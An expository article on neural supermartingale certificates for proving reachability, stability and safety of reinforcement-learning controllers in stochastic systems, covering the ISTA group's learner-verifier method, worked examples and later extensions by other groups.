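# Đorđe Žikelić's work with Chatterjee, Henzinger and Lechner on neural supermartingale certificates, and its influence

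## The research behind the collaboration, up to 2021

A neural supermartingale certificate is a neural network that serves as a mathematical proof about a controlled system with random behaviour, for instance that the system will end up in a safe region with probability 1. Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger developed the method between 2021 and 2023, at or with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, then IST Austria). They intended it for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Most of the method's components existed by 2021, in separate work on program verification, formal methods and control theory.

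### Why testing is not enough

A policy, or controller, is a function that picks an action from the current state of a system. Suppose the state is a single number x, the distance by which a vehicle has strayed from its line, and the policy steers back half of it: u = −x/2. The next state depends on the present state, the action and a random disturbance ω, such as wind:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ)

No one can tell how a neural network policy will behave in the long run by inspecting its weights. Engineers can simulate it, but in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) argued that this is not enough, because a simulation covers only a finite time and sampling gives only a bound on the probability of safety. They argued that a 99.9% guarantee is not good enough when millions of vehicles are on the road.

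A certificate is a function on states. If it satisfies a simple condition on single steps at every state, a property of the whole infinite run follows. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Without wind, the vehicle above obeys xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/2, so the function V(x) = |x| halves at each step. This proves that the vehicle returns to its line from any starting position, which no number of simulations could prove.

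If wind also pushes the vehicle by a random amount, uniform between −3 and 3, the next state from x = 4 lies anywhere between −1 and 5. V may then rise from 4 to 5, so a decrease is no longer guaranteed, but on average V still falls to about 2.2. The natural fix is to require a decrease only in expectation, which leads to supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. A gambler's money at a roulette table is an example, because each spin loses money on average even though any spin may win.

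A computer can check such conditions at only finitely many of the infinitely many states, but a Lipschitz constant lets a check at one point cover the points around it. The constant bounds how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. If a function has Lipschitz constant 2 and value 5 at some point, its values within a distance of 0.1 of that point lie between 4.8 and 5.2.

### Supermartingales in program verification

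Computer scientists first automated the search for such functions to answer a different question, whether a program that draws random numbers ever stops. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, introduced what the field now calls the ranking supermartingale (RSM). In the notation of control, it is a nonnegative function V for which some ε > 0 satisfies

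E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside a target set, where π is the policy and E the expected value over the noise. A quantity that cannot drop below zero cannot keep losing ε on average for ever, so the process reaches the target with probability 1. Later work, some of it Chatterjee's, added a bound on the expected number of steps: at most V(x₀)/ε from a starting state x₀.

In their example, a tortoise starts a race 30 units ahead of a hare and moves one unit per round. Each round, the hare has a probability of 1/2 of jumping a random distance between 0 and 10. The gap may grow in a round, but on average it shrinks by 1.5. Adding 9 to the gap keeps the function nonnegative even after the hare's last jump, so the expected length of the race is at most 39/1.5 = 26 rounds.

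To find such functions, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan fixed a linear form with unknown coefficients and used Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, to turn the condition "for all states" into a finite system that a solver can handle. This method is fast, but it only works when both the program and the function are linear. Their tool found no useful martingale or supermartingale for one of their benchmarks, an inverted pendulum under random disturbance, which is a standard control problem. Some programs that do stop also have no RSM. For example, a walk that moves up or down by one on a fair coin flip reaches zero with probability 1, but no RSM exists for it because its expected time to reach zero is infinite.

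An RSM can only prove termination with probability 1. In *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, published at a conference the following year, Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016) studied programs that terminate only with high probability. In one of their examples, x starts at 30 and y at 20. In each round, x increases by 3/8 on average and y decreases by the same amount, and the program stops once y is negative. But if x ever falls to zero or below, the program enters an endless inner loop. This is very unlikely but possible, so the program as a whole has no RSM.

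Their answer was the stochastic invariant, a set of states that the program leaves with probability at most p. An ordinary RSM inside the set shows that, with probability 1, the program either stops or leaves the set, so it stops with probability at least 1 − p. For the example, they used the condition that x is at least 1 when the program tests for the inner loop, with p = 10⁻⁵, and showed that the program terminates with probability at least 0.99999.

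The difficulty is then finding p. To do this, the three introduced the repulsing supermartingale, a function that starts out negative, is nonnegative on the forbidden states, and falls by at least ε per step on average. The process can reach a forbidden state only if the function rises to zero or above despite this tendency to fall. If no step can change the function by more than a constant c, Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on large deviations, shows that such a rise becomes exponentially less likely the further below zero the function starts. For one program whose variable starts at 10 and tends to decrease, they showed that the probability of the variable ever exceeding 500 is at most 5.06 × 10⁻⁶.

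Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić tested three small academic examples, all linear, and presented them only as a check on the concepts. The idea matters more here than the tool, because reaching the exit without first falling into the trap is a reach-avoid property, and the joint papers later combined both arguments in a single function. Žikelić was interested in the subject while still at Cambridge, his affiliation on the title page, when Chatterjee and Novotný were already at IST Austria.

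### Formal methods and the people at ISTA

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, supplied two techniques. Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain them. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. A program can carry such intervals through a long calculation without missing a possible outcome, but the intervals may grow too wide to prove anything.

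In counterexample-guided synthesis, one component proposes a candidate and another searches for an input on which it fails. The first component then uses each failure as data for its next attempt. Armando Solar-Lezama used this method to complete unfinished programs, and by 2015 Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, who also co-wrote the 2013 martingale paper, had applied it to Lyapunov functions for control. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) cites this line of work.

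Thomas Henzinger knew this field well, having taken his doctorate at Stanford in 1991 under Zohar Manna, a pioneer of program verification. Henzinger later supervised Chatterjee's doctorate at Berkeley. Chatterjee's 2007 thesis dealt with stochastic omega-regular games, in which players and chance move a token around a graph forever and the goal concerns the whole infinite play, such as visiting some place infinitely often. Chatterjee joined ISTA in 2009. Lechner came to the subject from neural networks, and in 2020 he, Henzinger and Mirco Giacobbe published a paper on networks with low-precision weights. ISTA's *Mirco Giacobbe* page lists Giacobbe under Henzinger's group, and he wrote his 2019 doctoral thesis at ISTA on systems that mix digital switching with continuous motion. Giacobbe then moved to Oxford and co-wrote two of the outside precursors below, which are therefore not entirely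 separate from the ISTA group.

### Neural certificates for systems without noise

Polynomial Lyapunov functions had long been the standard choice for automated search, although some simple stable systems have none. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, first presented in 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) instead used a neural network as the Lyapunov function and trained it together with the controller. Their learner samples states and minimises a loss that adds up violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Their falsifier then uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, to search for a state that violates those conditions, and adds any it finds to the training set. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold throughout the region searched, and the network is a certificate.

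They tested this on an inverted pendulum, a hovering aircraft, a vehicle following a path and a two-link balancing robot. The region from which the system provably returns to its target was 300% to 600% larger than with a linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook controller based on a linear approximation. The guarantee has two weaknesses. The check leaves out a small ball around the target, and for the aircraft and the robot they slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in the solver. Learning took about 235 times as long for the robot as for the pendulum.

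Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, removed the unverified gap around the target by using polynomial activation functions, which solvers can treat exactly. They certified systems whose controller is already fixed. On a two-variable example, the loop needed three rounds and two counterexamples to prove stability within a circle of radius 100. At radius 200, every network they tried with two hidden layers ran out of time. Even so, several later works adopted the learner-falsifier design, according to *PolarNet* (2026), and *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) still trains controller and certificate on counterexamples.

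The four ISTA authors' first paper on the theme, in 2021, applied a similar loop to policies that are Bayesian neural networks. Such a network has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a fixed number, and the policy draws fresh weights whenever it acts. With the usual Gaussian distributions, any weight can be arbitrarily large, so there is nearly always a tiny chance of a disastrous action. Lechner and colleagues therefore looked for an interval around each weight's mean within which every choice is safe, and had the policy reject draws outside it.

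Their certificate is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave while the controller's weights stay in the intervals. A second, ordinary neural network represents the set, which consists of the states where the network's output is at least zero. The verifier encodes the three requirements as constraints for an optimisation solver and returns any counterexample to the learner. They tested six combinations of task and network, on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance problem, all with piecewise linear dynamics. The search failed in five of the six without retraining on counterexamples, but succeeded in all six with retraining and initial data labelled by short simulations. In one pendulum case, it took 40 seconds to prove safety for all weights within two standard deviations of their means.

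Although the network's weights are drawn from a distribution, the proof contains no probabilities. It covers every permitted draw, even if an adversary chose the weights. This works because the designer controls the sampling and can reject a bad draw, which isn't possible with disturbances from the environment, such as wind. The system was deterministic, and the paper listed random environments as future work.

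### Neural ranking supermartingales for programs

In *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2021), working at Oxford, moved from Lyapunov networks to supermartingale networks by training the first neural RSMs. Their opening example is a collector who wants given numbers of red and blue marbles and draws a red one with probability 0.01 and a blue one otherwise. The obvious candidate for an RSM, the number of red marbles still missing plus the number of blue, falls by one at each draw but has no lower bound, because the surplus of blue marbles can grow without limit while the collector waits for red. The function max(red, 0) + max(blue, 0) avoids this problem, and a small network with two ReLU units can compute it (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise).

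The method runs the program, records states together with several possible successors of each, and trains the network so that its average value over the successors is lower than its value at the current state by a margin. Training does not use the source code. The checking step uses it to derive a formula for the network's true expected value after one pass through the loop, and a solver then searches for a state where the required decrease fails. In the same year, *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) made the rationale explicit for ordinary programs, which is that finding a proof is much harder than checking one.

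On each of 18 benchmarks adapted from earlier work, the method succeeded in at least eight of ten runs, though more slowly than existing tools. On each of 12 new programs, with features such as noise whose spread depends on the current state, it succeeded in at least nine of ten runs, while none of the three rival tools could prove termination.

The method also had considerable limits. It handled only programs with a single loop, and its networks had one hidden layer. A person had to derive the expected value by hand for continuous distributions. The success rate dropped when events were rare, as when the chance of drawing a red marble fell below 1 in 128, because the recorded runs contained too few red draws to learn from. The method could show only that a program terminates in finite expected time, not that it terminates with some probability below 1. *Quantitative Verification With Neural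 Networks For Probabilistic Programs and Stochastic Systems*, by Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023), later took up that question.

The ISTA group turned to random systems later in 2021. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) contrasted their work with that of Abate and colleagues, which they criticized for using a single hidden layer and handling only a restricted class of programs. The first criticism is weaker, because Abate and colleagues had written that their method extends naturally to deeper networks, and one layer had been enough for all their examples.

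The serious obstacle was the expected value E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))], which the verifier of a control system has to bound at every state. V and π may both be multi-layer networks, and f may be any well-behaved nonlinear function. The expected value generally has no formula, and averaging over samples gives only an estimate, which can't prove a bound. Control theorists had extended Lyapunov functions to random systems as early as the 1960s, but Lechner and colleagues found very few attempts to automate the search for such functions. Those attempts divided the state space into finitely many cells, and either proved a weaker form of stability or required the system to reach its target within a fixed time regardless of the noise. For a general nonlinear system with random disturbances and a neural policy, no existing method could produce a multi-layer network and prove that it was a ranking supermartingale.

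## The joint papers, 2021 to 2023

### Stability with probability 1

The stability paper of December 2021, with Lechner and Žikelić as equal first authors, supplied the missing method. Lechner and colleagues wanted to prove that a system returns to a chosen region from any starting state and then stays there, as a self-driving car should after drifting out of its lane. They used the ranking supermartingale (RSM) from program analysis as their certificate, with the chosen region as its target set.

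Earlier Lyapunov functions for random systems must equal zero throughout the target region, which is hard to train a neural network to do. The RSM instead has to decrease by a fixed amount ε. Because of this fixed decrease, the expected number of steps to reach the region is at most V(x₀)/ε, and the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt).

The vehicle from the previous section halves its distance from the line at each step, while wind pushes it by up to 3 in either direction. If the region is all positions within 6 of the line, then V(x) = |x| falls by more than 3 per step on average outside it. From x = 30, the vehicle therefore takes at most 30/3 = 10 steps on average to reach the region, and the probability that it takes 100 or more is at most 10%.

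Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with limited control force and on an inverted pendulum. Both tasks had two state variables and random noise. They trained neural policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then searched for certificates. The search succeeded on the linear system after four rounds and 559 seconds, and on the pendulum after two rounds and 176 seconds. The certificate networks had one hidden layer, a limit the team had criticized in the work of Abate and colleagues.

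They also assumed that the system cannot leave the region once it is inside. This holds for the vehicle and the region within 6 of the line, because 6/2 + 3 = 6. The assumption fails if the region is narrowed to within 3 of the line. V still falls by more than 1 per step on average outside the narrower region, so it is a valid RSM and the vehicle reaches the region with probability 1. But from x = 3 the wind can carry the vehicle out to 4.5, and in the long run it leaves again and again. An RSM does not have to decrease inside the region, so it does not guarantee that the system stays there.

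Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, removed the assumption. Matin Ansaripour, then at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, wrote the paper with the four, and it appeared at the verification conference ATVA in 2023. Let Δ be the furthest the system can move in one step and L the Lipschitz constant of V, so that one step can raise V by at most LΔ. A stabilizing ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function with two further properties, for some positive M, ε and δ:

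- V falls by at least ε on average wherever V ≥ M, even inside the region.
- V is at least M + LΔ + δ everywhere outside the region.

The first property brings the system to an inner core, where V ≤ M, with probability 1. If a step then takes the system out of the core, V is at most M + LΔ, and V must rise by another δ, even though it tends to fall, before the system can leave the region. The probability of this is at most (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ). With M = 1, LΔ = 2 and δ = 1, this bound is 3/4. The system returns to the core after each exit from the region, so the probability of fifty exits is at most (3/4)⁵⁰, less than one in a million, and the probability of infinitely many is zero. The vehicle keeps leaving the region of width 3, so no such function exists for it.

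Ansaripour and colleagues argued that the change is larger than it looks, because "reach and stay" is a harder class of property in formal methods than "reach". They also trained the policy together with the certificate, which the 2021 paper had only sketched, and succeeded on two tasks where the system can leave the region. On the pendulum, the first candidate certificate violated the conditions, but the loop produced a valid one after four rounds.

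### Reaching the target and avoiding danger

These certificates prove only that something happens with probability 1, and they ignore any danger on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2023, dealt with both problems. They introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). For a target set, an unsafe set and a probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V with four properties:

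1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. There is an ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a function exists, then with probability at least p the system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set. For p = 0.9, the value 1/(1 − p) is 10. V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, but it would have to rise to 10 before the system could enter the unsafe set.

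The proof uses Ville's inequality, under which a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at X₀ has probability at most X₀/λ of ever reaching a level λ. For example, suppose a gambler starts with $1, cannot go into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The probability of ever holding $10 is then at most 1/10. If it were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching $10 and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in losing games.

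The sequence of values V(x₀), V(x₁), … is usually not a supermartingale, because the fourth condition does not apply inside the target or where V exceeds 10. Žikelić and colleagues therefore defined a stopped process X, which equals V until the system reaches the target or V reaches 10. X is then fixed at 0 in the first case and at 10 in the second. Stopping never raises the value, so X falls by at least ε on average at each step until it stops, and is constant afterwards.

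X is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 0.1. X must also stop eventually, for the same reason that a system with an RSM must reach its target. With probability at least 0.9, X stops at 0, which means the system reached the target before V reached 10, and so before entering any unsafe state. The states where V is below 10 correspond to the stochastic invariant from 2016, and V also supplies the ranking argument.

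Neustroev (2026) drew attention to this step in *The Treachery of Certificates*. A certificate is a fixed function that can be written down, but the proof relies on a supermartingale, a random process derived from that function. One function can produce many supermartingales, depending on how the process is stopped or shifted. Neustroev wrote that even practitioners often confuse the two, and argued that the soundness of a proof depends on distinguishing them.

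The vehicle example shows how the slip can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the vehicle starts within 4 of the line, the target is within 3, and the unsafe set is at 5 or beyond. The function V(x) = |x|/4 is at most 1 at the start and at least 1.25 in the unsafe set, and it falls on average in between. Since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, V is an RASM for p = 0.2. The stopped process proves that, with probability at least 20%, the vehicle gets back to within 3 before it reaches 5 or beyond.

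The vehicle eventually strays to 5 with probability 1, because the wind keeps blowing after the vehicle has reached the target. On the line, V is zero, and the next gust can only raise it. Applying Ville's inequality to V directly would wrongly imply that the vehicle has at least a 20% chance of never straying to 5. A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the system reaches its target. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also builds its supermartingale with a stopping time, for systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

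### The learner-verifier loop

To find an RASM, Žikelić and colleagues trained the policy and the certificate as two networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Training both from scratch can be unstable, so they first trained the policy alone with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. They then alternated between a learner and a verifier.

The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a loss. Nonnegativity needs no term in the loss, because the certificate's output layer can only produce positive numbers. The main terms are:

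- **Initial states:** the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at the initial states in the training set.
- **Unsafe states:** the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe states in the training set.
- **Expected decrease:** for each training state outside the target, the learner samples several possible next states and averages V over them. There is a penalty unless this average is lower than the present value by a margin τK, which the verifier will also demand.
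- **Steepness:** a penalty on large Lipschitz constants, which make the verifier's work harder.

The learner can tolerate sampling errors because it only proposes a candidate, but the verifier needs a proven bound on the expected value of V at the next state. It computes this bound by dividing the range of the noise into cells, using interval arithmetic to bound V from above in each cell, and summing these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

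For the vehicle at x = 4 with V(x) = |x|, one can divide the wind into six cells of width 1, each with probability 1/6. Each cell puts the next position in a different interval, from [−1, 0] up to [4, 5]. The highest values of V in these intervals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the average of V at the next position is at most 16/6, or about 2.67. The true average is about 2.17, and with twelve cells the bound drops to about 2.42. Lechner and colleagues had compared such bounds with averages over 1,000 samples at 100 random pendulum states, and found them tight even with a modest number of cells.

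To cover all states, the verifier lays a grid over the state space so that every state lies within a distance τ, the mesh, of some grid point. At each relevant grid point x̃ it checks a stricter condition than the definition requires:

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. The margin covers the most that V and its expected next value can change between grid points. If the state moves by τ, the current value of V changes by at most L_V · τ. The action changes by at most L_π · τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and the expected next value of V by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The two bounds on the change in V add up to τK. For the vehicle, L_V and L_f are 1 and L_π is 1/2, so K = 2.5, and a mesh of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.25.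 At x = 4 the upper bound of 2.42 is well below 3.75, so this check proves that V decreases on average from every state between 3.9 and 4.1.

The conditions on initial and unsafe states involve no expected value, and the verifier checks them with interval bounds over whole grid cells. If every check succeeds, the algorithm returns the policy with its guarantee. If any check fails, it adds the failing states to the learner's training sets, retrains both networks and tries again with a finer grid. If it finds no valid certificate within a time limit, which was three hours in the experiments, it returns "Unknown".

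The procedure is sound because all the verifier's approximations are conservative. The verifier may overestimate an expected value or a Lipschitz constant and so reject a valid certificate, but it never accepts an invalid one. Suppose the vehicle's target is the region within 1.7 of the line. At x = 1.8, V falls by about 0.17 on average, so the condition holds there, but with a mesh of 0.1 the check requires a fall of 0.25 and fails. It succeeds with a mesh of 0.01, which reduces the required fall to 0.025.

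Finer grids take longer, and another round of training does not always produce a better network. "Unknown" may therefore mean that the policy is unsafe, that no certificate of this kind exists, or only that time ran out. High probabilities are harder to certify. For p = 0.9999, V must rise from 1 to 10,000, which tends to make it steep and the margin large. Other groups later addressed this problem with logarithmic certificates.

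### What the experiments proved

Žikelić and colleagues tried several values of p on each of three tasks and reported the highest that the verifier confirmed. No existing method gave reach-avoid guarantees for such systems over unlimited time, so they built a baseline from the 2021 method. The baseline trains an RSM without regard to the unsafe set, rescales it to be at most 1 at the initial states, and calculates a probability from the RSM's lowest value in the unsafe set. In a second experiment, they started with weaker policies that had been trained for 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. They tried either to certify these policies unchanged or to repair them by training policy and certificate together.

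| Task | Extended RSM | RASM | Weak policy, certificate only | Weak policy, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

The pendulum shows most clearly why it helps to train for both goals at once. A probability of 47.9% means that the RSM's lowest value in the unsafe set was only about 1.9 times the limit for initial states, while the RASM's was at least 12.7 times that limit. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because nothing in the baseline's training pushed the RSM's values up in the unsafe set.

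The repairs took four rounds on the linear system and three in collision avoidance. The pendulum repair still had no certificate after seven rounds, and the team concluded that the loop needs to start from a decent policy. Where the repairs succeeded, PPO with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for danger had not by itself produced a policy that the method could certify.

All these figures are lower bounds, and the policies probably do much better. In the linear task, the system starts no more than 0.05 from the target, while the unsafe strips begin at 1.4. The repaired policy for that task has a higher bound than the one with five times as much initial training, so the bounds partly reflect how well the search for a certificate went. The experiments show that the method works on small problems, but they provide little evidence about how safe neural policies usually are.

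### Limits of the method

The verifier needs the equations of the system, a Lipschitz constant for them and the exact distribution of the noise, and a proof about this model may not hold for the real machine. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Giacobbe, Henzinger, Žikelić and colleagues gave the example of a robot that moves towards a target and slips backwards a quarter of the time. Its distance from the target is a valid RSM, but if part of the path slopes, the robot slips more often there and the distance no longer decreases as required. They proposed a monitor that watches the deployed system and raises an alarm when the evidence against the certificate becomes strong enough, and they again used Ville's inequality to limit the probability of a false alarm.

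The state space must also be compact (closed and bounded), and the noise must either be bounded or consist of independent components. The most serious practical limit is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Lechner and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2021 and suggested using a finer grid only where necessary. The reach-avoid paper did this in a simple form, but all three of its tasks had only two state variables. The team's later work on compositional learning instead split a long task into shorter ones.

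### The 2023 survey

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), written for the verification conference TACAS, surveyed the two AAAI papers and presented them as one framework. With an empty unsafe set and p = 1, an RASM is an RSM. With an empty target and no strict decrease required, an RASM is a stochastic barrier function, which control theorists had used since 2007 to prove that a system probably avoids unsafe states. The same learner-verifier loop can therefore train, verify or repair a policy for reachability, safety or both.

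Chatterjee and colleagues also observed that nothing in the learner or the verifier is specific to these three certificates. They conjectured that the loop could work for any certificate on a compact state space whose conditions are inequalities between values, or expected values, of Lipschitz continuous functions. This would include certificates for more complicated properties that no one had yet designed, and perhaps some that are not supermartingales. They offered no proof or new experiments, and left the amount of computation needed in higher dimensions as an open problem.

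## Other groups build on and compete with the method, 2023 to 2026

### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) has to be steep when the required probability p is close to 1. For p = 0.999999, it must reach 1,000,000 at the unsafe states. If those states are a distance of 1 from the initial states, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999 however well it is trained, so the verifier needs an impractically fine grid.

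Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, dealt with this by taking the logarithm of the whole definition. None of them worked at ISTA, but they kept the ISTA team's learner-verifier loop and benchmarks. Their certificate, the logRASM, is at most 0 at the initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe states, which is only about 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The condition on expected decrease becomes

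log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside the target where V is below the unsafe level. If V satisfies these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary RASM, so the proof from 2022 still applies. A logRASM proves nothing that an RASM could not prove, but a network can represent it far more easily.

However, the new condition on V is stricter, because the exponential gives large values more weight. Suppose V is 2 now and will be 0 or 3 with equal probability. The average falls to 1.5, but the logarithm of the average of e⁰ and e³ is about 2.36, which is above 2, so the condition fails. Jensen's inequality implies that the new condition is harder to satisfy, although Badings and colleagues at one point cite it to say the opposite. In their experiments, the benefit of the lower threshold outweighed the effect of the stricter condition.

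The logarithm also makes verification easier. Adding a small amount to V multiplies exp(V) by a fixed factor, so the same small margin works at every state, whereas on the ordinary scale the margin must allow for the steepest slope anywhere. In one of their examples, with p = 0.9999, the ordinary check requires the RASM to fall by 200 at a state where its value is only about 148, which is impossible for a nonnegative function. The logarithmic check requires a fall of 0.02. They calculated that the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each variable, which means over 3,600 times fewer points in two dimensions.

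Badings and colleagues also found tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Nobody can efficiently compute the exact constant of a large network, so the ISTA team multiplied one bound per layer, which assumes that the worst cases in all layers coincide. In a small example, a change of 1 in the first input moves one hidden unit by 4 and another by 1, and the output gives these units weights of 1 and 2. The old method multiplies the total movement, 5, by the larger weight and gets 10. Multiplying each unit's movement by its own weight gives 4 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 6. A further refinement lowers the bound to 4, the exact value for this network. It treats a ReLU as the average of the identity and absolute value functions, which lets some effects of opposite sign cancel. On the networks in their experiments, the calculation took 0.2 seconds, while a specialised solver usually needed more than 100 seconds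 to find a better bound.

They then tested the improvements separately and together on the three tasks from the 2022 reach-avoid paper, at seven probabilities from 80% to 99.9999%. The table gives the highest probability each version verified.

| Task | Neither | Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 2D system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
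| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain on these tasks. On a harder layout of the linear system, the Lipschitz bounds also mattered, raising the result from 99% with the logarithm alone to 99.9999% with both.

The "Neither" column is compatible with the ISTA team's own figures of 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance, because the two groups tested the method under different conditions. Badings and colleagues wrote their own version of the older method, which differs from the original in several details, and stopped each run after 30 minutes (the ISTA team had allowed three hours). They also counted a probability as verified only if at least eight of ten runs with different random seeds succeeded. On the linear system, their version did better than the original, with 99.9% against 93.3%.

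With both improvements, the method also handled tasks with three state variables. It verified a probability bound of 99.9999% for an enlarged version of the linear system in about eight minutes on average, and 99.99% for a planar robot in about seven. No other version reached 80% for the robot. On a task with four variables, the method verified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

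### Programs and continuous time

Two other lines of work also used neural supermartingales, but for different kinds of systems and with different ways of checking the certificates. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2023 paper, bounds the probability that a program or control system ever enters a given set of states, such as those where a program violates an assertion. The certificate is a nonnegative function that is at least 1 in that set and does not rise on average outside it. By Ville's inequality, its value at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability of ever entering the set.

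Abate and colleagues' certificate is essentially the "avoid" half of an RASM on a different scale. Multiplying an RASM by 1 − p gives a function that is at most 1 − p at the initial states and at least 1 at the unsafe states. The certificate can therefore prove that the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state, but not that it reaches a target.

Their learner lowers the bound at sampled states. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution, then searches for a state that violates the conditions. The solver needs a formula for the expected value at the next state, a requirement the ISTA team had avoided by dividing the noise into cells. But the method needs no Lipschitz constants, and it allows unbounded state spaces and discontinuous dynamics, both common in programs. Badings and colleagues pointed out that SMT solvers cannot handle large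 networks, which limits the method.

Abate and colleagues compared two forms of training with an existing symbolic method that finds linear certificates. Training that used the program's code gave tighter or comparable bounds on all the existing benchmarks, and training on samples alone matched the symbolic method on more than half of them. They cited the ISTA stability paper as an earlier use of the same kind of loop, but their method is closer to the 2021 Oxford work on program termination.

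All these methods assume that time advances in steps, so a proof does not rule out that a vehicle crosses an unsafe area between two steps. Grigory Neustroev, Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina closed this gap in their work on continuous-time certificates, which appeared at AAAI in 2025. They replaced the expected change of V over one step with its expected rate of change. For a single variable that moves at average speed f(x) with noise of strength g(x), this rate is

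f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

Suppose a vehicle steers back to its line at a speed equal to its distance x from the line, with noise of strength 1. For V(x) = x², the expected rate of change is 1 − 2x², so V falls on average when x exceeds about 0.71. The verifier has to bound the network's first and second derivatives instead of an expected value over the noise. The network must therefore be smooth, which rules out the ReLU units of the ISTA papers. The method bounds the probability that a system reaches a set, avoids one, or eventually stays in one.

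### Requirements that never end

A delivery robot may have to return to its charger again and again, a requirement that no reach-avoid guarantee covers. This requirement is an omega-regular property, meaning a property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can describe. The automaton reads the run step by step, using its state as memory, and the run has the property if the automaton visits certain states infinitely often.

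One standard form is the Streett condition, a list of pairs of sets A and B. For each pair, the run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. If A marks the steps when a request is waiting and B the steps when the system answers one, the condition rules out a run in which requests keep waiting but the system stops answering.

Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy presented a certificate for such conditions at the verification conference CAV in 2024. It has one nonnegative function for each pair. The function must fall by at least ε on average in A outside B, may rise by a bounded amount in B, and must not rise on average anywhere else. If a run visits B only finitely often, then after the last visit the function never rises on average and falls by at least ε on average at each visit to A. Since it can't drop below zero, the visits to A must stop too. The certificate can prove only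 that a property holds with probability 1.

In 2025, two groups extended this to arbitrary probabilities, and each described its certificate as the first of its kind. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) came out in April, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) followed in May. Žikelić, by then at Singapore Management University, co-wrote the May paper, which does not cite the April one. The papers appeared consecutively in the same volume of the CAV 2025 proceedings, so neither group has a strong claim to priority.

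Both groups also looked for a set of states that the system leaves with only a small probability, and then proved that runs that stay inside it have the required property with probability 1. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić had used this argument in 2016 for programs that terminate with high probability.

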